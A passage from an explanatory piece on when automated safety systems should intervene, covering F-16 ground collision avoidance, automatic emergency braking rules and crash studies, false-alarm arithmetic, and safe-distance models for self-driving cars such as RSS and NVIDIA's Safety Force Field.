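The system performed 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 test flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command, and entered service in 2014. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The F-35 has had it since 2019. According to the FAA VAIL Project, the F-16 had no crashes of this kind in the first eight years after the system was installed.

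These saves are stronger evidence than the decline in airliner crashes, because in some of them no person could have recovered the aircraft. Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* describes a student pilot who lost consciousness and was less than four seconds from hitting the ground. The F-16 rolled upright, pulled 5 g and levelled off while the instructor watched from another aircraft. The total number of saves is still partly a matter of judgement, because in other cases a conscious pilot might have pulled up in time without help.

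On 2 December 2026, Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* reported that Israel had signed a contract worth tens of millions of dollars to install the system on its F-16s.

Taiwan asked for the system after a fatal crash in 2018 and is still waiting for it. Its older F-16s have analogue flight controls, and the system needs digital ones. In December 2025 a Taiwanese pilot blacked out, and his F-16 fell from 20,000 to 6,000 feet before calls from other pilots woke him. A month later, another Taiwanese F-16 crashed into the sea. A former instructor cautioned against blaming that crash on the lack of the system, which would not have worked if the mission computer had failed (NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼* (2026)). The defence minister hoped to begin installation at the end of 2026 and finish a year later.

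### The case against a wide caution zone

Fighter pilots often fly low to hide from radar or attack a target. At 400 knots, an aircraft covers 6.7 nautical miles in a minute. A mountain valley almost always has higher ground within that distance, and the pilot intends to turn or climb before reaching it. A caution 60 seconds ahead would sound for much of the flight, and an automatic recovery at that point would make the mission impossible.

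"Do not impede" ranks above "prevent collisions" because pilots can switch Auto GCAS off, and a system that interrupts them may end up protecting nobody. If a very sensitive system could prevent 98 percent of crashes but pilots used it on only half of their risky flights, it would prevent 49 percent. A system that intervened later and prevented only 80 percent of crashes would do better if pilots always left it on.

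Some pilots disable terrain warnings, and the patent *Aircraft ground collision avoidance and autorecovery systems device* describes numerous nuisance alarms as a common reason. Trombetta notes that crews of the C-17, a military transport, can set the minimum clearance height to 0 feet to avoid nuisance warnings, which stops the warnings entirely. After the NTSB raised cases in which light aircraft crashed with their terrain warnings switched off, a standards committee proposed sixteen improvements, including one based on NASA's version of Auto GCAS.

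### What a late recovery depends on

If a system waits until the last moment, its prediction must be accurate. Trombetta cites a NASA finding that older digital terrain maps could be wrong by hundreds of feet, and in some places by more than a thousand. In the 60° dive above, the aircraft descends at about 585 feet per second, so ground 300 feet higher than the map shows would leave half a second less to recover. That loss would matter little to a system that warns a minute ahead. Radar measurements from a space shuttle in 2000 reduced the typical height error to about 9 metres (30 feet), although errors are larger over steep ground. Where there are trees, the radar often measured the treetops, so the map errs on the safe side by showing the ground as too high.

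The aircraft must also perform as the computer expects. According to The Aviationist's *Watch an F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System save an unconscious pilot* (2016), the system could not move the throttle, so a recovery that required less power might fail. Designers can add a buffer to allow for prediction errors, but a larger buffer makes the recovery start earlier and so more likely to interrupt the pilot unnecessarily. Engineers have adjusted both the path predictions and the buffers since the 2010 tests, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe*.

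A last-moment recovery also leaves no time for a second attempt, whereas an airline crew that responds badly to a caution can still react to the warning half a minute later. Altunkaya and Özkol tested their recovery method in 850 simulated dives, and it succeeded in 849. In the other dive, there was no later stage to prevent the crash.

LeClair and colleagues propose a minimum reliability standard for late recoveries. When a recovery begins, the system must be more likely than an average pilot to avoid the terrain in the time left. In their example, the system intervenes when one flight in 1,000 would otherwise hit the ground, so its recoveries must fail less than once in 1,000. But 999 of those 1,000 interventions would be unnecessary. If the system waits until almost every flight would crash, nearly all its interventions are needed, and even a recovery that sometimes fails saves lives.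 The standard is therefore easier to meet at the last moment, even though each recovery is harder to carry out.

### Which conditions favour each design

Early warnings suit an airliner. It normally flies well above the terrain, so a caution rarely conflicts with what the crew intends, and climbing away disrupts the flight little. Its two pilots are unlikely to be incapacitated together. It also needs more height to recover than a fighter because it cannot manoeuvre as hard. The table shows that a 2 g pull-up from a 30° dive needs more than two and a half times the height of a 5 g one, and certified autopilots generally command at most about 2 g.

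A last-moment recovery suits an agile aircraft that flies low on purpose and whose pilot may black out, provided its terrain map and performance model are accurate.

Less agile aircraft can gain some time by turning as well as climbing. Trombetta's system for heavy aircraft continuously predicts three or five escape paths and lets the pilot continue as long as at least one is clear. Once it predicts that every path will hit terrain within the safety margin, it flies the one with the most time left. Flight tests in a Learjet, using simulated terrain, suggested that three paths were enough if all included a climb.

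Light aircraft may need both warnings and automatic recovery, because warnings alone have not prevented enough crashes. LeClair and colleagues propose a system that alerts the pilot first, then recovers automatically while a disoriented civilian pilot would still have 4 to 10 seconds to react. The pilot could disconnect it at any time. They advise against levelling off as soon as the immediate danger has passed, because the aircraft might still be below the next ridge and have to recover again.

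## Cars: collision warning followed by automatic braking

Almost all new cars in the United States can brake automatically when a collision is imminent, and most warn the driver first. LeClair and colleagues propose the same order for light aircraft, but a car spends much of its time within seconds of something it could hit. In a city it passes parked vehicles, people on the kerb and drivers slowing to turn, and nearly all of these encounters end harmlessly. The limit is contact with a vehicle or person ahead, and slack is usually measured as the time to collision or the share of braking ability still unused.

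### From tracking to full braking

In the first stage, the system tracks objects ahead without the driver noticing. Radar measures their distance and closing speed, and a camera helps to tell a stopped car from a road sign or a bridge. The computer estimates which objects lie in the car's path and how soon the car would reach them.

The second stage is a warning, usually a sound and a symbol. The driver may be looking at a phone or a passenger, so the sound matters more.

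In the third stage, the car prepares its brakes by raising the pressure slightly, until the pads almost touch the discs. This doesn't slow the car, but it removes part of the delay before hard braking. Suppose a car is travelling at 80 km/h, its hardest braking on a dry road is 9 m/s², and preparation cuts the delay from 0.3 to 0.1 seconds. The car then stops in 4.4 m less. If it would have stopped just short of an obstacle with preparation, it would hit the obstacle at 32 km/h without it.

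Partial braking comes next. One second at 3 m/s² slows the car from 80 to 69 km/h. If full braking follows, the car stops about 8 m sooner, because it travelled less during that second and needs less distance to stop from the lower speed. The jolt also gives the driver a second warning. If the danger was not real, the car has lost 11 km/h, which is unpleasant but seldom dangerous.

In the last stage, the car brakes as hard as it can. Designs differ in how many of these stages they use, and some early low-speed systems braked without any warning.

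The driver can usually override the automatic braking. The UN rule for trucks and buses, published on EUR-Lex, requires that the driver be able to take back control at any time, for example by steering or pressing the accelerator to the floor.

### When the brakes have to come on

The formula from the wall example gives the last moment at which automatic braking can still prevent a collision. With a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking of 9 m/s², the results for a stationary obstacle are:

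| Speed | Braking must start at | As time to collision |
|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 10 m | 0.9 s |
| 80 km/h | 34 m | 1.5 s |
| 100 km/h | 51 m | 1.8 s |

The same figures hold for a vehicle ahead that moves at a steady speed, if the first column is the closing speed.

A driver can also avoid a collision by steering. If a swerve has to move the car 2 m sideways and the tyres can accelerate it sideways at 6 m/s², the swerve takes about 0.8 seconds at any speed. At 80 km/h, automatic braking therefore has to start about 0.7 seconds before the driver's last chance to swerve, and a driver who was about to change lanes would find that braking a nuisance. Below about 33 km/h, it is already too late to swerve by the time the brakes have to come on. Low-speed braking is the easier case because, if the obstacle is real, the intervention is almost certainly necessary.

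Time to collision works poorly when the vehicle ahead is braking. Suppose two cars travel at 80 km/h, 12 m apart, and the front one starts braking at half the acceleration due to gravity, or 0.5 g. At first the closing speed is zero and the time to collision is infinite, the same problem that TCAS II has with two aircraft flying side by side. After one second, distance divided by closing speed gives 1.9 seconds, but the true figure is 1.2 seconds because the closing speed is still growing. The braking needed to avoid impact shows the danger more clearly. After the 0.3-second delay, the following car would have to brake at about 7.5 m/s², five sixths of what its brakes can do. That share would be higher on a wet road, so this measure, as in the wall example, depends on a correct estimate of the surface.

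Pedestrians are harder to predict than cars. A car travelling at 50 km/h has to start braking 1.1 seconds before it would hit someone. A person crossing the road at 5 km/h covers about 1.5 m in that time. If the centre of the car would hit that person, they are still about 0.6 m outside its path when it has to start braking, and someone waiting at the kerb may be standing in the same place.

### UN Regulation 152 and FMVSS 127

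Two sets of rules govern these systems. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 152*, which covers cars and light vans, took effect in January 2020 for countries that apply UN vehicle rules. The US counterpart is Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), a 2024 rule from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* still gives September 2029 as the compliance date for most new vehicles.

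| | UN Regulation 152 | FMVSS 127 |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds at which braking for vehicles must work | 10–60 km/h | 10–145 km/h |
| Speeds at which braking for pedestrians must work | 20–60 km/h | 10–73 km/h |
| Approaching a stationary car, with no help from the driver | No contact up to about 40 km/h; at 60 km/h, impact at no more than 35 km/h | No contact up to 80 km/h |
| Time between warning and braking | At least 0.8 s, if the system can foresee the collision that early | No minimum |
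| Can the driver switch it off? | Yes, with at least two deliberate actions, until the next start | No, with a few exceptions |

The UN regulation requires the system to demand braking of at least 5 m/s² when a collision is imminent. It allows the warning to come as little as 0.8 seconds before the braking, which is too late for many drivers to avoid the collision themselves. In the US tests that include a driver, the brake pedal goes down one second after the warning. A driver who reacted that fast under the UN minimum would press the pedal 0.2 seconds after the car began to brake. Manufacturers may warn earlier, and a warning well before the braking gives the driver time to act.

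FMVSS 127 specifies in detail how the warning must sound and look, but little about when it must come. The sound must pulse 6 to 12 times a second and be 15 to 30 decibels louder than the average noise inside the car, and the car must mute or turn down music while it plays. A steady red symbol must appear close to the driver's line of sight. When approaching another vehicle, the car must warn before it brakes, though it may skip the warning if adaptive cruise control is keeping the distance.

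In the US tests, the car approaches a dummy vehicle that is stationary, moving at 20 km/h or braking, and fails if it touches the dummy. The stationary and 20 km/h tests begin five seconds before the collision would occur, which at 80 km/h is 111 m from a stationary vehicle. In the braking test, both vehicles start at 50 or 80 km/h, 12 to 40 m apart, and the dummy slows at 0.3 to 0.5 g. The worked example above, with a 12 m gap and 0.5 g, is the hardest combination at 80 km/h.

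The standard requires cars to avoid collisions at up to 100 km/h (62 mph). Above 80 km/h, however, the driver also brakes in the test, and the automatic system only has to add whatever braking is missing. From 100 to 145 km/h, the system must operate, but no test checks whether it avoids a collision.

### Tests for false braking

A system could pass all these tests by braking for everything, so FMVSS 127 adds two tests in which the car must not brake hard. In one, the car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate of the kind that road crews lay over trenches. The plate, 2.4 by 3.7 m and 25 mm thick, reflects radar strongly, but a car can cross it safely. In the other, the car drives between two parked vehicles. The Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) corrected the standard but kept both tests.

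The car fails the test for false braking if it brakes at least 0.25 g harder than the driver does. One second of extra braking just below that limit slows the car by almost 9 km/h, so a car can pass even if it brakes noticeably when it shouldn't. A false warning does not count as a failure.

The tests cover only a small part of what a car meets on the road. They take place in dry weather, with clean sensors, and never under a bridge or an overhead sign, so a car that brakes for the shadow of an overpass could pass both tests. Truck drivers told the US government that guardrails on curves and shadows from overpasses had triggered false braking, according to Land Line's *NHTSA*, an article in a truckers' magazine.

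The UN rule is broader but vaguer. A UNECE amendment (2021) requires a design that keeps collision warnings to a minimum and avoids emergency braking when no collision is imminent. The manufacturer must demonstrate this in a general safety assessment of the system. The assessment can cover many more situations than tests with a steel plate and two parked cars, but the result depends on which situations the manufacturer and the assessor think of. According to GovInfo's text of the 2024 rule, NHTSA considered accepting documents about a manufacturer's design process instead of test results, but kept the tests.

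### Why most warnings can be false

An accurate system can still give mostly false warnings, because danger is rare. Suppose that one moment in 10,000 is dangerous, and that the system warns in 99 percent of dangerous moments and 1 percent of safe ones. In a million moments, it will give 99 correct warnings in the 100 dangerous moments and 9,999 false warnings in the 999,900 safe ones. Only about 1 percent of its warnings are correct.

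In general, if p is the share of dangerous moments, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate,

share of warnings that are real = p × d ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Better detection hardly helps. If the system caught every dangerous moment, the share of real warnings would still be about 1 percent. Fewer false alarms make a large difference:

| False-alarm rate | False warnings per million moments | Share of warnings that are real |
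|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 91% |

For half the warnings to be real, false alarms have to be about as rare as danger itself.

If a moment lasts one second, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100 means a false warning every 100 seconds, which nobody would tolerate. At 1 in 10,000, a false warning comes about every three hours of driving. Situations that call for emergency braking are much rarer. If a driver meets one every 1,000 hours, false braking must also happen no more than once every 1,000 hours for at least half the interventions to be justified. Even at that rate, a million cars each driven for an hour a day would together brake unnecessarily 1,000 times a day.

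Narrowing the caution zone reduces false alarms, but the system usually misses more dangers as a result. If the false-alarm rate fell to 1 in 10,000 and detection fell from 99 to 90 percent, slightly less than half the warnings would be real, and the system would miss 10 of every 100 dangerous moments instead of 1.

Warning first and braking later reduces this conflict. Suppose the car brakes only if a second check, as accurate as the first, confirms the danger. That check confirms 98 of the 99 real warnings and about 100 of the 9,999 false ones, so about half of the braking is justified, compared with only 1 percent of the warnings. Waiting serves as such a check because many apparent dangers disappear within a second, when the car ahead finishes its turn or the pedestrian stops at the kerb.

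The calculation assumes that the two checks fail independently. If the camera misreads a shadow now, it will probably misread it again half a second later. Checking the camera against radar is more useful, though a steel plate may also cause a false radar reading. The same problem occurred on an Airbus near Bilbao, when two sensors froze together and the computers rejected the third sensor's reading.

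### Drivers who stop trusting the system

Drivers, like pilots and controllers, may stop responding to a system that often gives false warnings. Under the UN rule for heavy vehicles, as published on EUR-Lex, false warnings and false braking on real roads should not be so common that they encourage drivers to turn the system off.

Most drivers seem to leave front crash prevention on. Reagan and colleagues (2018), in *Crash avoidance and driver assistance technologies – Are they used?*, checked cars that owners had brought to dealers for service and found it on in about nine out of ten. Systems that warn about drifting out of a lane were on in only about half. Drivers often cross lane markings on purpose, so lane warnings are more often unwanted. These figures don't show whether drivers respond when a collision warning sounds.

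False braking is more serious than a false warning because it can cause a crash. In February 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation after 354 complaints about unexpected braking in Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y, and another after 278 complaints about the Honda Accord and CR-V. In May 2023 it began investigating certain Freightliner trucks. Land Line reports 18 complaints of these trucks braking "without an actual roadway obstacle", in some cases to a complete stop in their lane. That investigation was still active in late November 2026.

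Complaint counts are a poor measure of how often false braking happens. Many drivers never complain, and some of those who do may not have seen what the car reacted to. Calculating a false-alarm rate from the 18 complaints would also require the number of hours driven.

Under FMVSS 127, drivers who lose patience with the system cannot switch it off, except in police vehicles, when towing, or in low-range four-wheel drive, which is meant for slow off-road driving. Car designers are therefore under less pressure to avoid nuisance braking than the designers of the F-16's Auto GCAS, which pilots can switch off, but false braking still endangers the people behind.

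### The crash evidence

Several studies have compared crash rates with and without these systems. Cicchino (2017), in *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems*, analyzed police-reported crashes in 22 US states from 2010 to 2014. Cicchino works for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. The study compared cars whose buyers had paid for an optional system with cars of the same models without it, and adjusted for other factors that affect crash risk. It also examined two Volvo models with a standard low-speed system that braked at up to 19 mph (31 km/h) without warning the driver. There were no cars of the same models without the system, so the study compared them with other makers' luxury cars.

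The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which car manufacturers share data with NHTSA, has run larger studies. Its 2022 study matched equipment records for 47 million vehicles, from model years 2015 to 2020, with police reports from 13 states. Its 2025 study covered 98 million vehicles and model years up to 2023.

In *Effectiveness of front crash prevention systems in reducing large truck real-world crash rates* (2021), Eric Teoh, also of the IIHS, compared crashes per mile for heavy trucks at 62 trucking companies from 2017 to 2019.

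These are the reductions in crashes in which the equipped vehicle ran into the one ahead:

| Study | Warning alone | Low-speed braking, no warning | Warning and braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicchino, cars | 27% | 43% | 50% |
| PARTS 2022, cars and light trucks | 16% | – | 49% |
| PARTS 2025, cars and light trucks | – | – | 49% |
| Teoh, heavy trucks | 44% | – | 41% |

There is strong evidence that automatic braking in cars prevents more crashes than a warning alone. Cars with both had about 32 percent fewer rear-end crashes than cars with only a warning in Cicchino's study, and about 39 percent fewer in the PARTS 2022 study. The difference was larger for crashes with injuries. Compared with cars that had neither system, cars with both had 56 percent fewer in Cicchino's study and 53 percent fewer in the PARTS study, while cars with only a warning had 20 and 19 percent fewer. A larger effect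 on injuries is plausible because braking makes a crash less severe even when it comes too late to prevent it.

Newer systems are somewhat better. PARTS found that they reduced crashes by 52 percent in model years 2021 to 2023, compared with 46 percent in model years 2015 to 2017. Automatic braking for pedestrians and cyclists reduced frontal crashes involving them by only about 9 percent, which fits the difficulty of judging whether someone at the kerb is about to step out.

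Trucks are the exception, because the warning alone did as well as the warning with braking. Its three-point advantage is too small to mean much. Across all crash types, Teoh found 22 percent fewer crashes with warnings and 12 percent fewer with braking systems. Truck braking systems also warn the driver, so one would expect them to do at least as well as warnings alone.

There are several possible explanations, and the study's data are not enough to distinguish between them. Truck drivers are professionals whose employers may review their warnings, so they may respond better than private motorists. A truck needs a long distance to stop, so useful warnings have to come early. Designers may have set a cautious threshold for automatic braking because a needless emergency stop in a loaded truck is dangerous. The two groups of trucks may also have differed in their routes or drivers.

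### What the comparisons can separate

Cicchino's study compared warning-only and combined systems on different car models, with different sensors and thresholds. A newer radar might therefore account for some of the gap between 27 and 50 percent that seems to come from braking. Buyers who pay extra for safety equipment may also drive more carefully, and statistical adjustment can remove only the differences recorded in the data. The PARTS studies are larger, which reduces chance error but doesn't remove this kind of bias.

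The low-speed result has a different weakness, since Volvo buyers may differ from buyers of other luxury cars. Still, a 43 percent reduction in rear-end crashes without any warning suggests that much of the benefit comes from automatic braking at low speeds, where many of these crashes happen. If warnings and low-speed braking prevented crashes independently, together they would prevent 58 percent (1 − 0.73 × 0.57). The combined systems prevented 50 percent, even though they also braked at higher speeds, so warnings and braking probably prevent some of the same crashes.

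None of the studies can show which stage prevented a particular crash. In a car with both a warning and automatic braking, a driver may brake in response to the warning, the jolt of partial braking or the sight of brake lights ahead. The studies also provide little information about false braking that ended harmlessly, because police reports record only crashes.

Cicchino found one possible drawback. Cars with warning and braking were struck from behind 20 percent more often than the same models without them. Abrupt braking could explain this, because it gives the driver behind less time to react, whether or not the braking was necessary. But the low-speed systems also braked abruptly, and cars with those systems were struck from behind 12 percent less often, so the cause is uncertain. Suppose a group of cars would otherwise run into 100 others and be hit from behind 100 times. With warning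 and braking combined, the figures would be 50 and 120. The total falls from 200 to 170, but some of the people in the 20 additional crashes would not otherwise have been in a crash.

The increase can also distort estimates of how well automatic braking works. Analysts often don't know how far each car has driven, so they use the number of times cars are struck from behind to estimate exposure to traffic. This works only if the equipment doesn't change how often cars are struck. If automatic braking raises that number by 20 percent, a true reduction of 40 percent in striking crashes looks like 50 percent, since 0.6 ÷ 1.2 = 0.5. Cicchino avoided the problem by calculating crashes per insured vehicle year.

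### Do drivers use up the margin?

A driver who trusts the car to brake may follow more closely or look away more often, which would offset some of the time gained by the system's faster reaction. At 100 km/h, a system that reacts one second sooner than the driver starts braking 28 m earlier, so following 28 m closer would cancel that gain.

*Integrated Vehicle-Based Safety Systems Light-Vehicle Field Operational Test* (Sayer et al., 2011) found that drivers followed other cars slightly more closely after warnings were turned on. Sayer and colleagues lent specially equipped cars to 108 drivers for 40 days and kept the warnings silent for the first 12. Drivers spent about 21 percent of their following time within one second of the car ahead during the silent period and about 24 percent afterwards. The cars did not brake by themselves, and they also gave warnings about lanes and curves, so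 the test can't show how people respond to automatic braking, and 40 days is a short time to form a habit.

Crash statistics already include the effect of any such adaptation. If drivers in Cicchino's study followed more closely because they had the system, the 50 percent reduction is what remained after they did so, which means they didn't use up the whole safety benefit. The system might have prevented more crashes if they had kept their distance, but police reports can't show how many. The effect could also change as drivers get used to automatic braking, although the slightly better results for newer models give no sign of a growing problem.

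### The US deadline

In 2016, before any US rule required automatic braking, 20 automakers agreed to put it on at least 95 percent of their light vehicles, and the last heavier models met that goal in 2026, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). The agreement required only modest braking. A system qualified if it slowed the car by 10 mph in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both, so a car could enter the faster test at 25 mph, hit the target at 15 mph and still qualify. Many current models do much better, but FMVSS 127 would require new cars to avoid contact at far higher speeds.

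In 2024 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the industry's main association, asked NHTSA to reconsider the standard, and in January 2025 it went to court. The court put the case on hold the following month while the government reviewed the rule, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. The association argues that available technology can hardly meet the standard. Its president said the rule would make cars drive erratically and confuse their drivers unless NHTSA changed it substantially, according to *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a Reuters story in French on Boursorama.

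The steering example shows that the objection has some basis. To avoid contact at 80 km/h without help from the driver, the car must start braking when many drivers could still swerve. Some would have done so, and for them the braking is unnecessary. The association's statement does not show how often this would happen on real roads. A manufacturer can reduce unnecessary braking with better prediction, for instance by having the car recognise that the driver has started to turn the wheel.

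On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed delaying its automatic emergency braking mandate from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031 for major manufacturers, and from 2030 to 2032 for small ones. The 2029 date remains in force unless NHTSA adopts the change in a final rule, even though the announcement is titled *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*.

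NHTSA bases the proposal partly on its own preliminary tests of 2025 models. The agency says current systems have trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The announcement gives no pass rates or impact speeds, so it doesn't show how far typical cars fall short of the standard. In the formal notice, which Land Line quotes, the agency says it is uncertain whether manufacturers can comply by 2029 and worries that they might be unable to sell some vehicles.

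Safety groups oppose the delay. In a statement quoted in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026), Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called it unnecessary and found it odd that the same department is speeding up approval of driverless cars, which also rely on automatic braking. NHTSA had earlier estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year. It put the cost at $354 million a year and the net benefit over the vehicles' lifetimes at $5.82 to $7.26 billion.

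The proposal would also clarify how precisely test drivers must hold their speed, and add a procedure to check that a car detects faults in its braking system and warns the driver. NHTSA is asking for data on false braking and the risks of unexpected braking. The public has 60 days to comment after the proposal appears in the Federal Register.

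## Self-driving cars: safe distance computed from worst-case braking

Automatic emergency braking starts when a collision is already close. A self-driving car also controls its following distance, so it can leave enough room to stop if the car ahead brakes hard. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposes a formula for that distance. The three researchers, who worked at Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, call their method Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

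RSS is meant to ensure that a car never causes a collision and that it allows for reasonable mistakes by other drivers. It can't prevent every collision, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, for example, cannot escape if the cars around it close in. The method expresses five rules mathematically: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, be careful where you can't see, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

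The reason for seeking a proof was that test driving takes too long. Human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours. To show that a car is a thousand times safer, a company would have to drive it some 30 billion miles and repeat the test after every software change.

### Four assumptions and a formula

The formula covers two cars in one lane. It rests on four assumptions:

- the follower's response time, ρ
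- the follower's greatest acceleration during that time, a
- the braking the follower guarantees afterwards, b
- the leader's hardest braking, B

Let v be the follower's speed and u the leader's. In the worst case, the leader brakes at B just as the follower is speeding up. During the response time the follower travels v × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² and reaches a speed of v + a × ρ. It then needs (v + a × ρ)² ÷ (2 × b) to stop, while the leader stops in u² ÷ (2 × B). The gap has to cover the difference:

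minimum distance = v × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v + a × ρ)² ÷ (2 × b) − u² ÷ (2 × B)

If the result is negative, the minimum is zero.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 s, acceleration of 2 m/s², guaranteed braking of 4 m/s² and leader's braking of 8 m/s². The follower covers 10.25 m before it brakes and another 55.1 m while braking from 21 m/s. The leader stops in 25 m. The minimum distance is therefore about 40.4 m, or two seconds of driving. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

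| Changed assumption | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| Follower guarantees 6 m/s² instead of 4 | 22.0 m |
| Follower does not accelerate while responding | 35.0 m |
| Leader can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8 | 45.4 m |
| Response takes 1 s instead of 0.5 s | 56.5 m |
| Leader can stop instantly | 65.4 m |

The threshold therefore depends on the assumptions. If the car leaves a gap of 22.0 m because its designer assumed it would brake at 6 m/s², but the brakes deliver only 4 m/s², it can hit the stopped car ahead at about 44 km/h.

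### The proper response

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a situation dangerous when the gap and the sideways distance are both below their minimums, so a car in the next lane doesn't count. A dangerous situation requires a "proper response". During the response time, the follower may do anything except accelerate faster than a. After that it must brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The leader only has to avoid braking harder than B.

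The proof starts at the moment the gap shrinks to the minimum safe distance. The follower still has just enough room for the proper response to work, so the cars cannot collide before the gap is safe again or the follower has stopped. The same argument applies each time the gap becomes too short. With several cars nearby, the self-driving car works out a response to each one separately and follows the strictest response.

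### One threshold or several stages?

RSS has only one threshold. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) sorts situations into only two classes, RSS-safe and RSS-dangerous. Mobileye's web page *Responsibility Sensitive Safety* describes a car that brakes as soon as the gap is too short.

A car often crosses the RSS minimum distance before the car ahead has braked at all. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2018), in *Vision Zero*, contrast RSS with emergency braking based on time to collision, which does not react to a car close ahead moving at the same speed. The region inside the RSS minimum is therefore a caution zone with a single stage.

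The response in that stage is usually mild. If the leader in the example keeps a steady speed, the follower needs to slow only from 20 to 19.5 m/s to reduce its minimum distance by 2.8 m. It can then speed up, get closer than the minimum distance and brake again, because the original rule has no hysteresis. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) uses RSS to switch from the main controller to a backup, and returns to the main controller only when the distance condition is "robustly satisfied".

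The 2018 paper also proposes a system for human drivers in which braking builds up at a limited rate. If that rate is 2 m/s³, the car in the example loses only 1 m/s in the first second and reaches a braking rate of 4 m/s² after two. The paper's formula, which has no separate response time, then gives a minimum distance of 44.3 m. The paper argues that a false alarm would be less dangerous with such gentle braking, so designers could make the system more sensitive and use it at high speeds too.

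Other researchers have added stages. Chai, Zeng and colleagues (2020) adapted RSS for adaptive cruise control because the long following distances in RSS reduce traffic efficiency. *RSS Model Improvement Considering Road Conditions* describes a version by Chai and colleagues that divides the distance into three areas. Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2022) propose a fuzzy logic model in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*. It grades danger on a scale instead of classifying situations as either safe or unsafe. They compared it with RSS and two UN models on recordings from German motorways, and report that it slows down gently and early, as careful drivers do, to avoid braking hard later.

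### NVIDIA's Safety Force Field

*An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (Nistér, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar method from the chipmaker NVIDIA. It assigns each road user a "claimed set", which is the space the road user could occupy at each moment if it braked at any rate between a required minimum and the physical maximum. Before two claimed sets overlap, both road users must start a safety procedure, normally firm braking while following the lane. They may do something else, such as swerve, if it reduces the overlap at least as much. When one car follows another, only the follower has to brake, because braking by the leader would not help.

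For the two cars at 20 m/s, the claimed sets touch when the gap is 25 m. RSS gives the same figure with a response time of zero. NVIDIA leaves each manufacturer to account for reaction time by making sure the car sends its braking command early enough. If a manufacturer allows for the same half-second and the same acceleration, the distance is again 40.4 m.

Like the F-16's automatic recovery, the Safety Force Field sets the last moment at which a planned manoeuvre still works. Nistér and colleagues acknowledge that a car relying on this constraint alone would not give a comfortable ride, so the ordinary driving software handles earlier, gentler slowing.

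The two methods differ more when cars change lanes. RSS calculates lengthways and sideways distances separately and requires at least one of them to be safe. When a driver edges diagonally into a congested lane, neither distance is safe for a while, and Nistér and colleagues argue that a method with separate distances cannot allow this merge. The Safety Force Field compares the shapes of the claimed sets in both directions at once.

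Assumptions about sideways acceleration are hard to choose even without congestion. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, part of the documentation for an open-source RSS library, considers cars 2 m wide in lanes 3 m wide, leaving 0.5 m on each side. If drivers can drift for two seconds before correcting, and correct no faster than they drifted, the assumed sideways acceleration has to stay below 0.1 m/s². At that limit, a car would need almost eight seconds to change lanes. Intel therefore suggests assuming a sideways acceleration of 0.2 m/s² for drifting and 0.8 m/s² for correcting.

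### IEEE 2846 and the choice of assumptions

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) has standardised the list of assumptions in its standard 2846, which is explained in a set of slides (IEEE, 2022). For each of several common situations, the standard names the properties of other road users that a developer must consider. When the self-driving car follows another car, the property is the leader's hardest braking. When another car is behind it, the list includes that driver's response time, acceleration and weakest braking. For a pedestrian crossing the road, the list includes walking speed and response time.

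The slides give the limits as symbols, without numbers, and the standard sets no pass mark for any situation. Developers have to decide what is "reasonably foreseeable", defined as technically possible and happening at a credible or measurable rate. For example, studies collected for the standard measured pedestrians at an average of 1.5 m/s on one type of crossing and up to 12.4 m/s when running across a junction. In two seconds, a pedestrian covers 3 m at the lower speed and about 25 m at the higher one. A car that always allowed for the higher speed would have to slow down for almost everyone on the pavement.

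A few regulations do give numbers. According to the slides, German rules let developers assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s², which would raise the distance in the example to 45.4 m. UN Regulation 157, for cars that drive themselves in a motorway lane, uses a threshold for vehicles that cut in. As Mattas and colleagues describe it, the car must avoid a collision if

time to collision > closing speed ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

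To stop before hitting a wall, a car approaching at 10 m/s must begin to respond when it is still about 1.2 s from impact at its current speed, assuming a 0.35 s delay followed by braking at 6 m/s².

### Tests on recorded traffic

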